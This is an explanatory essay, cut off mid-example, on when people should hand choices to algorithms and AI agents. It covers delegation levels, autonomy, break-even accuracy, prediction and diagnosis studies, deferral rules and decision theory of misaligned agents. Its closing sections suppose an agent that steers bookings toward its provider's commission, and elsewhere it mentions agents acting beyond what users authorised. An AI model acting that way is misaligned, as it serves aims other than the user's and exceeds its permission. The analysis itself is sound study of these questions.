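# When to let an algorithm decide for you: conditions, thresholds and their justification

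## What it means to hand a choice to an algorithm

Delegation to an algorithm means letting a computer program make and carry out a choice that a person could have made. People already do this when a navigation app picks their route, an investment service buys and sells funds for them, or a car does the steering. AI agents have widened the practice. An agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task of many steps on someone's behalf, such as finding, reserving and paying for a hotel. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes the change as a move from systems that mostly answered questions to systems that act for the user. The question of when people should be willing to delegate is older than these agents. In *Algorithms Challenge Human Autonomous Choice*, Gal (2017) asked under which conditions people would give up making their own choices, using examples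 such as a washing machine that reordered its own detergent.

Suppose Ruth asks an agent on her phone to book a flight to her brother's wedding, rebalance her savings by buying and selling holdings until the split between shares and bonds is back where she set it, reschedule her blood-pressure tablets based on last week's readings, and choose whom she should date. Most people would hesitate to hand over at least one of these choices, though not all would pick the same one. The software handles each request in much the same way, by reading some data, comparing options and committing to one. But the requests differ in how bad a mistake would be, whether Ruth could undo it, how well anyone can say what a good result would be, and whether she wanted to make the choice herself.

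In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults with some experience of AI how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), travel averaged 2.40, personal finance 2.07, medicine and physical health 1.95, and mental health and emotional support 1.51, the lowest of nine domains. Answers varied widely. In personal finance, 17.0% of answers were for handing over everything and 18.7% for handing over nothing. About 62% of respondents had a positive view of AI, so the averages are probably higher than they would be for the general public.

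### Degrees of delegation

Ruth has more options than yes or no. Engineers have long graded how much a machine does without a person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment. Five levels are enough for most everyday choices, and the flight shows how they differ.

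| Degree | What the agent does | If Ruth does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggests flights, perhaps in order of merit | No booking |
| A default she can reject | Fills in the form with one flight, which Ruth submits or changes | No booking |
| Action after approval | Picks a flight, asks, and buys it once she agrees | No booking |
| Action with a veto | Announces the flight, waits an hour, then buys it | The agent books |
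| Standing authority | Buys the flight and tells her afterwards, or doesn't | The agent books |

Advice and defaults fall short of delegation, since Ruth still decides and still acts, even if a ranked list or a completed form steers her. Approval is a halfway case. The sharp break comes between approval and veto, because there the meaning of silence changes. (Some defaults take effect unless a person objects, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension. Those belong with the veto.)

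*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes a similar ladder. Under what Miller calls override, the subordinate goes ahead until the supervisor steps in, and he warns that the supervisor is not guaranteed to do so in time. A version of the scale on the aviation safety site SKYbrary gives the human only a restricted period for the veto. An hour may be plenty for a flight, but if the agent moves a tablet from the evening to five in the morning, Ruth can veto the change only if she is awake.

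People seem to care about how much they delegate as well as the result. The student users in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) felt more regret about delegating when an agent did something they had not authorised than when its output was wrong. Wheeler and colleagues also asked respondents how they would want the AI to go about each task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% described help or collaboration, 48.0% described the AI doing the job itself, and 25.6% described both. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want the AI to do much of the work while they keep oversight or the last word. Their count supports this only in part, because 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept a right of review, approval or override. The other respondents may have taken such a right for granted, but the survey does not show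 whether they did.

Besides authority, Miller's account of what someone like Ruth hands over includes the breadth of the task and the resources that go with it. A subordinate told "Get me to LAX on Monday" has far more to decide than one told which website to use and whether to reserve a car, and a spending limit of $5,000 is a different delegation from a limit of $100. Breadth is harder to control with AI agents because people instruct them in ordinary, loose sentences, and *Babysitting AI Agents* points out that such sentences leave the agent more discretion. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn 2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene asks, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" An employer who tells an employee to sort out a problem does not add that the employee should obey the law and spend less than the whole budget. Ruth's request about dating could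 cover sorting profiles, writing the messages, or choosing one person and booking the table, and she may find out which only afterwards.

An agent's capability does not determine any of these settings. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's independence as a separate design decision. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the top, observer. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch but has no other control. A very capable agent can work at a low level if its developer makes it consult the user before every step, and a less capable one can run alone on a simple, well-defined job. So Ruth needs more than evidence that an agent is good at booking flights to decide how much authority to give it.

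### Delegating and being subject to an algorithm

All of this assumes that Ruth picked the agent, but the people an algorithm affects often had no part in choosing it. When a bank uses software to decide on loans, it delegates its own choice, not the applicant's, yet a refusal may keep her from buying a house or starting a business. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, gives loan decisions as an example of how automation can undermine autonomy by narrowing people's options. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, discuss similar cases: risk scores in criminal justice and systems that grade schoolteachers.

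A person can delegate a decision to a program or be subject to a decision made by the same program. Ruth delegates if she chooses to let a dosing program set the dose of her tablets, and she has to ask whether the arrangement is good for her. If her clinic runs the program and she learns of the new dose from the label, she is subject to it, and somebody has to justify the arrangement to her. Rubel and colleagues hold that people have a claim to be subject only to systems they could reasonably endorse.

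Statements of principle tend to leave unclear which humans should choose to delegate. One of the Asilomar AI Principles, which Conn discusses, holds that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, which would allow the clinic's manager to make that choice. Prunkl notices the same gap in Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls's "decide-to-delegate" model, in which humans stay free to choose which decisions they delegate. She notes that the model's requirements differ greatly depending on whether "humans" means users, operators or citizens.

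Some cases are mixed. Danaher (2019) describes tools that people take up for their own purposes and that also shape which options they see. Dating services fit this description. Ruth joined one freely, but its software determines which profiles her agent can pick from. Her fourth request is therefore partly delegation and partly subjection to a system, since she had no say in how it works.

### Personal autonomy

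Worries about both relations usually concern personal autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own decisions and values. Philosophers commonly give autonomy two conditions, competence and authenticity. Competence consists of the capacities a person needs to reason about what to do and then do it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) lists memory, imagination, planning, self-control and the regulation of emotion. Authenticity requires that a person's motives and values be her own, not the product of manipulation or some other distorting influence.

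According to Rubel and colleagues, the philosopher John Christman proposes a test for authenticity. A person imagines reflecting at length on her values, including how she came by them. If she would then feel alienated from them, unable to fit them into a life story she could accept as her own, the values are not authentic. Prunkl keeps authenticity but replaces competence with agency, by which she means the effective capacity to make choices and take charge of the important parts of one's life. Agency requires real options as well as the ability to think clearly.

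Rubel and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Marina Oshana, who argues that a person needs control over her circumstances, a range of attractive options, and "substantive independence" as well. Substantive independence includes basic security, enough money that nobody can use it to control her, freedom to hold values that powerful people dislike without reprisal, and protection from misinformation that would cripple her ability to act. Rubel and colleagues decline to choose between Christman and Oshana. They take alienation from one's own values as evidence that self-government has gone wrong somewhere, and they hold that bad social conditions can undermine it even when a person's psychology is in order. An agent could therefore leave Ruth's judgement and values intact and still weaken her position, for example if only one company's agent could reach her accounts and the company could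 change its terms whenever it liked.

Autonomy can also be local, over a particular kind of decision, or global, over the course of a life. If Ruth lets the agent book her flights for ten years, she may get worse at finding a cheap fare but still govern her life as well as ever. Buijsman and colleagues allow that a programmer who codes better with an assistant but less well alone may have lost nothing that matters. They are much more troubled by a loss of control over one's decisions and values. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, borrow Charles Taylor's example of a red light, which interferes with what a driver is doing but hardly affects her autonomy, while hindering someone's religion is a serious matter. Handing over the search for flights is more like being stopped at a red light.

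### Why a free choice to delegate may still be unwise

On Prunkl's account, Ruth keeps her autonomy when she delegates, so long as her decision is voluntary and informed. Prunkl gives the example of Sarah, who is busy and asks her friend John to do the grocery shopping, telling him to choose what he wants. Nobody forces Sarah to ask John or to eat what he brings home. Prunkl thinks this reasoning applies to AI almost unchanged. Laitinen and Sahlgren likewise count consenting to guidance by others among the things a person can do autonomously. Gal uses the term "choice paradox" for the fact that turning one's choices over to an algorithm is itself a choice.

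This is a good answer to anyone who thinks delegation and self-government are incompatible, but it leaves open whether Ruth did well to delegate. She can freely and knowingly hand her savings to a program that then loses them. The grocery story is also easy to accept partly because it involves a single shopping trip and a friend, and little harm follows if he forgets the milk.

Oshana's examples are at the opposite extreme: a person who joins a monastic order that controls every part of life, and a wife who decides, after reflection and in line with her own values, to have no say in her household's large decisions. Oshana holds that neither is autonomous afterwards, because they no longer have the power to manage the important parts of their lives. Christman's conditions concern only the person's psychology, so under them the monk could still be autonomous if he would not, on reflection,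 feel alienated from his vows.

Even if Christman is right, the fact that Ruth freely made the arrangement does not show how well her life goes under it. If Oshana is even partly right, the argument from free choice gets weaker as the delegation gets broader and harder to take back. The argument is strong enough to justify delegating the choice of a flight, but less clearly so for a standing order over money, health and company all at once. Laitinen and Sahlgren give a further reason for caution. They hold that autonomy has to be exercised, so someone with a fully developed capacity to run her own life who never uses it is missing part of her autonomy.

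### Thresholds and the strength of the claim

A threshold is the level that an algorithm or a situation must reach before delegation is acceptable. Ruth needs one because reliability and risk come in degrees, but she must either let the agent act or not. Thresholds are familiar in ethics. Laitinen and Sahlgren describe the full capacity for self-determination as a "range property", meaning that adults have more or less of it, but everyone above a sufficient level has the same full right to run their own life.

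Feng and colleagues sketch a threshold for agents. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of test tasks with no user involved. An agent that reaches a chosen success rate, T, qualifies for the highest level of independence. If it falls short, the evaluator adds help in steps, first approvals and rejections, then advice, until the agent reaches T. They also propose certificates in which an outside body states the highest level of independence at which an agent may operate, given its tools and setting. If either changes, the developer has to apply again. The procedure measures how much help an agent needs to reach T, but it does not supply the value of T, which Ruth lacks.

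Thresholds can also depend on the situation. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* gave agents wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work but wanted to confirm anything irreversible that other people would see. Different degrees of delegation also need different thresholds. A dosing program might be good enough to act after Ruth approves but far from good enough to act unless she objects.

A threshold for delegating a choice to an algorithm may be meant to support any of three claims. The weakest is that Ruth may delegate, meaning that she wrongs nobody by doing so and nobody has grounds to stop her, even if delegating is foolish. A stronger claim is that she should be willing to delegate. The reasons she already has favour being open to it, so a flat refusal would be a mistake by her own standards, although she can still keep a particular choice because she enjoys making it or wants the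 practice. The strongest claim is that she ought to delegate, so others could blame her for deciding for herself.

The three claims need different support. The first mainly requires Ruth's free and informed consent and no harm to others. The second requires evidence that the algorithm would serve her aims about as well as she would, or better. The third requires reasons that outweigh any she has for deciding herself. A matchmaking program with a good record might support the first claim about Friday's date, and conceivably the second, but it is hard to imagine a record that would oblige Ruth to obey it. A dosing program that prevented strokes could come closer to supporting the third, particularly if she has children who depend on her.

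Surveys of what people want cannot establish any of these claims. Wheeler and colleagues estimated that each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, went with about 0.47 of a point more desired automation, but respondents may trust an agent that does not deserve it.

Whether Ruth should be willing to delegate, the claim most everyday cases turn on, depends on these conditions:

- Comparative reliability: whether the algorithm chooses better than she would.
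- Shared aims: whether it pursues what she wants or something else, such as its provider's profit.
- Stakes: how much a bad choice would cost.
- Reversibility: whether she could undo the choice, and at what price.
- The value of choosing: what making the choice herself is worth to her, apart from how it turns out.
- Consent: whether she agreed knowing what she was agreeing to, and would stand by it on reflection.
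- The ability to take the decision back: whether she can check what the algorithm does and resume control.
- Effects on others: who else has to live with the result.

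## Whether the algorithm decides better than the person

Ruth's agent will sometimes book the wrong flight, but so will Ruth. In *To err is algorithm* (2017), an article on the robotics site Robohub, Juan Mateos-Garcia offers a simple rule for when an algorithm's mistakes are worth putting up with. His example is an online video company that has to match adverts to millions of videos. He writes *a* for the algorithm's accuracy (the probability that it makes the right decision), *r* for the reward from a right decision and *p* for the penalty for a wrong one. The expected value of a decision, meaning its average value over many repetitions, is then

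*ar* − (1 − *a*)*p*

and this is above zero when

*a*/(1 − *a*) > *p*/*r*

The odds that the program decides correctly have to be higher than the ratio of the harm from a wrong decision to the benefit from a right one. A bad film suggestion does the viewer almost no harm, so a program that is usually wrong can still be worth using. If the harm from a wrong decision is nine times the benefit from a right one, the program has to be right more than nine times in ten.

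The video company could not afford to pay people to do the matching, so without the algorithm it would make no decision, which counts as zero under the rule. Ruth, however, can book the flight herself. Suppose a good flight is worth $60 to her and a bad one costs her $40. An agent then meets the rule if it is right more than 40% of the time. One that is right half the time meets it, and its bookings are worth $10 each on average. But if Ruth picks a good flight 80% of the time, her own bookings are worth $40 each on average.

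The rule can also be too strict. If the right dose of a tablet is worth 10 and the wrong dose is worth −90, a program that is right 88% of the time has an expected value of −2 and fails the test. But if Ruth has to take some dose and would get it right only 80% of the time, her expected value is −10, so she is better off with the program.

### The break-even accuracy

The rule omits the person's own accuracy. The version below adds it, using a derivation that is new to this report and not Mateos-Garcia's. Let *h* be Ruth's accuracy, *v* the value of choosing for herself and *c* the effort she saves by delegating. All amounts are in the same units.

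Value of delegating: *ar* − (1 − *a*)*p* + *c*

Value of deciding herself: *hr* − (1 − *h*)*p* + *v*

Since *ar* − (1 − *a*)*p* is the same as *a*(*r* + *p*) − *p*, a −*p* appears on both sides and cancels. Delegating is worth more when *a*(*r* + *p*) + *c* is greater than *h*(*r* + *p*) + *v*. Dividing by *r* + *p* and rearranging gives

*a* > *h* + (*v* − *c*)/(*r* + *p*)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy, at which delegating and deciding oneself have equal expected value. For the flight, *h* is 0.80 and *r* + *p* is 100. If Ruth values choosing at $5 and saving the effort at $3, the break-even accuracy is 0.80 + (5 − 3)/100, or 0.82. At that accuracy, the expected value of using the agent is 0.82 × 60 − 0.18 × 40 + 3 = $45, and the expected value of booking the flight herself is 0.80 × 60 − 0.20 × 40 + 5 = $45.

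The ratio of penalty to reward, which determined the answer for the video company, doesn't matter here because Ruth faces the same reward and penalty whoever books. Only the difference between a right and a wrong decision matters, along with how often she and the agent each get it right. If she takes no pleasure in choosing flights (*v* is zero), the break-even accuracy falls to 0.77, and she can sensibly use an agent that is a little worse at it than she is. If *v* were $25, the break-even accuracy would be 1.02, which no agent could reach.

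The formula assumes that a mistake costs the same whoever makes it, which is often false. Ruth's bad bookings might be flights with a long layover, while the agent's might be flights to the wrong city. If the agent's mistakes cost $90 and hers still cost $40, the break-even accuracy rises from 82% to 88%. Mateos-Garcia acknowledges a similar simplification in his model, which gives every kind of error the same penalty. He also says his assumption "that algorithms err but humans do not" is clearly untrue.

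### People against formulas

Psychologists have been comparing *a* and *h* for almost a century. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the research to a 1928 study of parole in Illinois by the sociologist Burgess. For each of 3,000 offenders, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and number of previous offences, favoured success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizeable share of the cases undecided.

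In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from two numbers, an aptitude score and a high-school record. The counsellors had both numbers, the results of several other tests, an eight-page form completed by the student, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as accurately as the equation did, and men's grades less accurately.

Paul Meehl collected about 20 such studies in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, and found the statistical method equal or superior in every one. By 1996 he and Grove had collected 136 studies of health and behaviour. They counted a study for one side only if the gap in accuracy was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula did better in 64 studies, the clinician did better in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. The eight had no obvious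 feature in common, so they do not point to any field where human judgement reliably does better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

Extra information did not make up for the clinicians' disadvantage. In most of the studies they had more information than the formula, and they never had less. Experience and training made little difference either. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. One explanation is that people are good at gathering facts about a case but much worse at combining them into a prediction, because they weigh the same fact differently from one case to the next.

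These results should trouble anyone who trusts her intuition when making decisions, but they apply only partly to Ruth. The clinicians were predicting how other people would turn out, and somebody later recorded what happened. Ruth knows things about herself that no psychiatrist knew about a prisoner, and many of her choices have no recorded outcome to judge them by.

Ties also count differently for Ruth. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should favor the formula because a formula usually costs less to use. That is reasonable for a parole board, which saves effort and has no personal stake in making the predictions itself, so its *c* in the break-even rule is larger than its *v*. But when Ruth would enjoy making a choice more than she would mind the effort, a tie counts against delegating.

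### Language models against doctors

The formulas in Meehl's studies mostly combined a handful of scores. A language model can read the notes themselves, and researchers have now tested several against doctors. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used 79 cases from a Boston hospital's emergency department. OpenAI's model o1 and two attending physicians each listed the likely diagnoses at three stages of the patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told their source, and for more than 80% of the lists they could not tell whether a doctor or the model had written them. The figures below are the percentages of cases in which the list contained the right diagnosis or a very close one.

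| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 65.8 | 54.4 | 48.1 |
| First assessment by a doctor | 69.6 | 60.8 | 50.6 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7 | 75.9 | 68.4 |

A study published in *Science* in April 2026 compared the AI model o1 with physicians on 76 cases from one hospital. At triage, the model was right or nearly right in 67.1% of cases and the physicians in 50.0% to 55.3%, according to the medical reference service epocrates. That is 51 patients for the model and 42 for the better physician. The model's lead shrank to 3.8 points at admission, as more information came in. A difference of nine patients in one hospital is too small to establish the size of the gap precisely, though current models are probably stronger than o1, which dates from December 2024.

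Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has produced a much wider gap on a more artificial test. It makes one language model play a panel of five doctors, in which one proposes diagnoses, one picks tests, one looks for flaws in whatever the others favour, one watches costs and one checks the work. The system starts with a short summary of the patient and has to ask for everything else. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts its accuracy on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* at about 83%, compared with about 36% for doctors who could look things up.

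In one case the patient kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. An ordinary model investigated nerve disease, while MAI-DxO linked the symptoms to an old gastric bypass and a diet with almost no fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and found scurvy. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes the doctors in the comparison as generalists. A generalist would normally refer a patient like that to a specialist, so 36% is a poor estimate of *h* for an ordinary appointment.

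Other comparisons are closer. *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* covered 154 emergency patients at a university hospital in Zhejiang, China. Fifteen junior doctors gave the right main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, and the best of five models, DeepSeek-V3, was right 90.0% of the time. *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* reported 92% for the human experts and 97% to 99% for three versions of ChatGPT, but found no clear evidence that the models were better at diagnosis. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists’ Support* gave nine models and three grades of doctor the same questions about breast cancer and found no significant differences between the models and the doctors.

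The models' lead in these studies is widest where people perform worst, as with junior doctors, generalists facing puzzling cases, and anyone whose patient has just arrived. The studies differ too much in their cases and grading to prove the pattern, but we would expect it if *h* varies more between settings than *a* does. Ruth therefore has to ask who would decide if the algorithm did not. If she would otherwise ring the clinic, a dosing program has to do better than the clinic, which is harder than doing better than her own guesses about how to adjust her tablets.

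Her *a* may also differ from the published one. The model in the Boston study worked from records that hospital staff had written, and a program that has only Ruth's own account of her symptoms may well do worse. Two of the researchers express caution in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), an NPR report. Raj Manrai says that the findings do not support replacing doctors, and Adam Rodman doubts that the model would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

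### What an average hides

Suppose the break-even accuracy for Ruth's tablets is 82%, as it was for the flight, and a dosing program gets 90% of doses right overall. That average could combine 95% for the four-fifths of patients whose kidneys are healthy with 70% for the rest. If Ruth has kidney disease, she should not delegate, because the program's accuracy for patients like her is 70%, which is below the break-even.

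Real comparisons show such differences. In the Zhejiang study, three models significantly outperformed the junior doctors overall. Gemini-2.0 was not one of them, but it was one of two models that did better than the doctors on respiratory disease. A patient with a bad cough and a patient with chest pain might have reason to prefer different models. Brodeur and colleagues warn that their own results could vary with the diagnosis, the patient and the hospital.

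No formula determines which group Ruth should count herself in. She has kidney disease, but she also has an age, a sex, a weight and a list of other medicines. Each detail she adds makes the group more like her but leaves less evidence about it. She can usefully check whether the program does badly for some group to which she plainly belongs. Her own average can mislead her in the same way. Someone who books good flights 80% of the time may do so because she nearly always flies the same route, and that figure may not hold for other routes.

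An average over patients can also hide dangerous mistakes. On a set of teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues gave the write-ups of o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, a perfect score for reasoning in 78 of 80 instances, against 28 of 80 for attending physicians. They then looked separately at diagnoses that are dangerous to miss, because accuracy alone does not reflect how severe a disease is. On those diagnoses, o1-preview did not do significantly better than the physicians. A patient who cared mainly about avoiding the worst outcomes would have had much less reason to prefer it.

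#### Facts the program lacks

Ruth may have information that the program lacks. Perhaps the evening tablet makes her dizzy, and on Thursdays she drives home late. Similarly, the emergency-room model had only text, whereas a doctor can also see that a patient is grey in the face. But the clinicians in the older studies had extra information too, and it seldom helped them, so having it is not always a reason to overrule the algorithm. An extra fact is a good reason when it is rare and obviously decisive, like the Thursday drive, and a much stronger one than a vague sense that one's own case is special. Often it is better to enter the drive into the program and see whether its answer changes.

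#### Changed conditions

An algorithm that has been accurate so far may not stay accurate. Mateos-Garcia gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu outbreaks from people's searches and failed when their search habits changed. He expects accuracy to fall as an algorithm takes on more decisions, partly because it faces more unusual cases and partly because people have a reason to game a popular algorithm. For example, an airline that learns how booking agents rank flights can move its charges to places the agents don't check.

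In *Machines are more productive than humans until they aren't, and vice versa*, Zanardelli (2025) simulated organisations that gave tasks to people, machines or both. Automation was most valuable when cases were not too different from those the machine had learned from, but it struggled to match people on cases that differed more. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they do not show that any particular product will fail on unfamiliar cases.

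People also do worse in unfamiliar conditions, and Ruth may handle a market that is new to both of them no better than her savings program does. The change in the market matters for delegation if it lowers *a* more than *h*. Ruth is more likely than the program to detect the change if she reads the news and the program uses only prices.

#### Calibration

An algorithm is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. A fairly accurate program can still be badly calibrated, for example if it is right 80% of the time but states 99% confidence every time. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview was clearly better than the older model GPT-4 at naming the right diagnosis (88.6% against 72.9% on 70 cases). But when they asked for the probability of a disease before and after a test, it did only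 about as well as GPT-4 on four of the five topics.

Poor calibration matters a great deal if Ruth wants the algorithm to decide the easy cases and pass her the hard ones, but little if she hands over every case.

### Deferral case by case

So far Ruth has been choosing between delegating all her bookings and none. She could instead tell the agent to book when it is likely to be right and otherwise leave the booking to her. The standard way to do this is the reject rule that C. K. Chow developed in early research on machines that read printed characters. The machine estimates its chance of error for each case and decides the case itself only if that chance is below a fixed limit. The limit is the loss from passing a case on, divided by the extra loss from a mistake.

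Both come from Ruth's numbers. A mistake leaves her $100 worse off than a good booking. Passing a booking to her leaves her $18 worse off on average than if the agent had got it right, because her own mistakes, one in every five bookings, cost an average of $20 per booking, and she spends $3 worth of effort but gains $5 from choosing. So the agent should keep a booking when its estimated chance of error is below 18%, which is the 82% break-even accuracy applied to each flight.

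Delegating only some decisions can be considerably better than delegating all of them. Suppose 70 of every 100 trips are routine, and the agent gets 95% of these right. The other 30 involve awkward connections, and it gets 60% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 84.5%, which is above break-even, so delegating everything yields $47.50 a trip, slightly more than the $45 from delegating nothing. If the agent instead hands the awkward trips to Ruth, and she gets 80% of them right, the average rises to $54.10 a trip.

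That depends on Ruth being as good at awkward trips as at any others. If she gets only 55% of them right, each one she takes back is worth $20 to her, compared with $23 if she had left it with the agent. A good deferral rule therefore needs an estimate of her chance of error in each case as well as the agent's. The agent's estimates also have to be calibrated. If it estimates a 95% chance of being right on the awkward trips, it will never pass one on. Ruth also has to be ready to decide when a case reaches her, and people who supervise a mostly reliable system often aren't.

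Deferral also makes comparisons easy to get wrong. The agent in the example could advertise 95% accuracy, but that figure leaves out the 30 trips it declined, so comparing it with Ruth's 80% on all 100 would be unfair. Grove and Meehl excluded comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgement but the formula had to predict for everyone, because the clinicians might have won by skipping the hardest cases. Anyone who quotes the accuracy of a system that defers should also give the share of cases it decides.

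### Choices with no answer to check

Judging accuracy requires someone who can tell a right decision from a wrong one. Ruth can find out whether her flight got her to the wedding in time and what other tickets cost. A diagnosis is usually right or wrong as a matter of fact, though it may take a test to find out which. The standard for treatment is less definite. When Brodeur and colleagues tested the model on managing patients, the graders used scoring guides based on the views of 25 experts, so "correct" meant roughly what those experts would have done.

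*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) distinguishes prediction from judgement in making a decision. Prediction fills in missing information about the world. Judgement, in the paper's sense, means working out what each outcome would be worth. A scan might show a one-in-three chance that a lump in the liver is malignant. Whether to remove it also depends on how bad it would be to operate on a harmless lump and how bad it would be to leave a cancer alone. In the break-even rule, *a* can measure the quality of a prediction, but *r* and *p* come from judgement.

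Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can do the judging. This assumption may be too strong, since an agent that had read ten years of Ruth's messages could probably make good guesses about what she cares about. Ruth would still be the one to say whether those guesses were right.

For a career or a partner, most of the difficulty lies in judgement, and it is unclear what would make *a* high or low. Defining the correct choice as the one Ruth would have made herself rules out the possibility that she chooses badly, and people do sometimes pick the wrong job. It also makes her accuracy 100%, so with the same *v* and *c* as before, the break-even accuracy is 102% and no algorithm can qualify.

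Another proposal is to ask her in ten years whether she is glad of the choice. This at least allows for mistakes. But she will never meet the person she would have married otherwise, so she cannot compare. The choice will also have changed her. After ten years as a surgeon she may value what surgeons value, and if she had become a teacher she might have been just as glad of that. An algorithm could score well on this test by steering people towards lives they get used to.

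Under a third definition, a choice is correct if Ruth would make it after thinking carefully with all the relevant facts. By this definition she can be wrong, and an algorithm could in principle be right more often. This is probably the closest of the three to what people mean by choosing well. But nobody can observe what Ruth would have chosen under those conditions, so nobody can count how often a matchmaking program gets it right. A company that claims 90% accuracy in matching couples must be measuring something else, such as how many people replied to a message or how many couples were still together after a year.

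Ruth can still use an algorithm for the parts of these choices that do have answers. A program can estimate what a job will pay, how long the commute will take or how likely she is to finish the training, and she can check how accurate its past estimates of each have been. A student could use Sarbin's two-number equation to predict their college grades, but not to judge whether they should go.

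## Whether the algorithm pursues the person's own aims

Ruth's agent could be excellent at finding flights and still book her a poor one because its provider earns a commission from the airline. In the break-even rule, a choice counts as right only if it is right for Ruth. An agent can fail that standard through error or through misalignment, which is a difference between what the algorithm pursues and what the person wants. Progress in AI tends to reduce errors more than misalignment, since a more capable agent with the wrong aim may pursue it more effectively.

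People routinely delegate to agents whose aims differ somewhat from their own. Investors hire advisers who charge fees they would rather not pay, and patients see doctors who spend less time on them than they would like. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) use these examples in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* to argue that such delegation can be sensible. In their model, whether to delegate depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its aims match the person's, and its reach, meaning the range of options and situations open to whoever decides.

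### Delegating every decision

Suppose first that the agent pursues exactly what Ruth wants and differs from her only in its beliefs. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, ask when a person should be willing to give such an expert power of attorney, so that the expert's probabilities settle any decision she might face. Their answer is a condition they call total trust. If *A*(*X*) is the agent's estimate of some quantity *X*, and *R*(*X*) is Ruth's, she totally trusts the agent when

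*R*(*X*, given that *A*(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

for every quantity *X* and every number *t*. If she learned that the agent expected her savings to grow by at least $500, she would have to expect growth of at least $500 herself, and the same would have to hold for flight delays, blood pressure and everything else. Dorst and colleagues prove that Ruth totally trusts an agent if and only if, for every possible decision, she expects to do at least as well by letting it decide as by deciding herself.

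This no longer holds if there is a single gap in her trust. Suppose the savings agent makes its estimates in steps of $10, and when it estimates that a fund will gain $100 or more, Ruth expects only $70, because its past estimates have run high. If the agent has to choose between the fund and a deposit that pays a certain $99, it will choose the fund exactly when its estimate is $100 or more. On those occasions, Ruth expects to end up $29 worse off than with the deposit. She would do better to take the deposit every time, so she should make this decision herself.

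Total trust still leaves room for disagreement. *Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. When she says exactly 75%, the listener thinks 70% is closer to the truth. But when he knows only that she has said 75% or more, he puts the chance at 75%. If a bet is worth taking only when the chance of rain is above 72%, the forecaster would take it whenever she said 75% or 100%. The chance of rain across those days is 75%, so the listener gains by letting her decide. He would gain even more by hearing the forecast first and refusing the bet on the 75% days. Ruth, too, may do better by hearing the agent's advice and deciding for herself than by delegating, when she has time to listen and has information the agent lacks.

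Trust can also be limited to one subject. As Dorst and colleagues put it, people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

The requirement is much harder to meet when aims may differ as well. Suppose Ruth could learn exactly what the agent believes and pursues. Herrmann and colleagues prove that she should be willing to delegate every decision only if the agent would share every preference she would then have between courses of action. If the two disagreed about even one pair of actions, some possible decision would consist of just that pair, and Ruth would expect to lose by delegating it. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and aims, and that the range of possible decisions is wide enough to include such pairs. An agent that gives any weight to commission fails the test, because two flights could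 be so nearly equal that the commission would settle the choice.

No human adviser would meet this requirement either. The theorem concerns only willingness to delegate each possible decision, so Ruth might still do better on average by handing over a whole bundle of decisions, including a few she would rather have made herself. The requirement is also weaker when she delegates only one kind of decision. If every airline on her route pays the same commission, for example, an agent that pursues commission as well as her comfort will rank those flights just as she would.

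### How much misalignment is too much

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Alice can open the box and take what is inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own she always opens it, because she gets 2 on average.

She could instead let Bob decide. Before he does, he looks into another box and sees one of the three values, so he knows that value is not in Alice's box. If he rules out 8, for example, her box must hold −5 or 3, which average −1, so she would want it left shut. If Bob wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would make good use of this information. But his payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal probability, and leaving it shut still gives him nothing.

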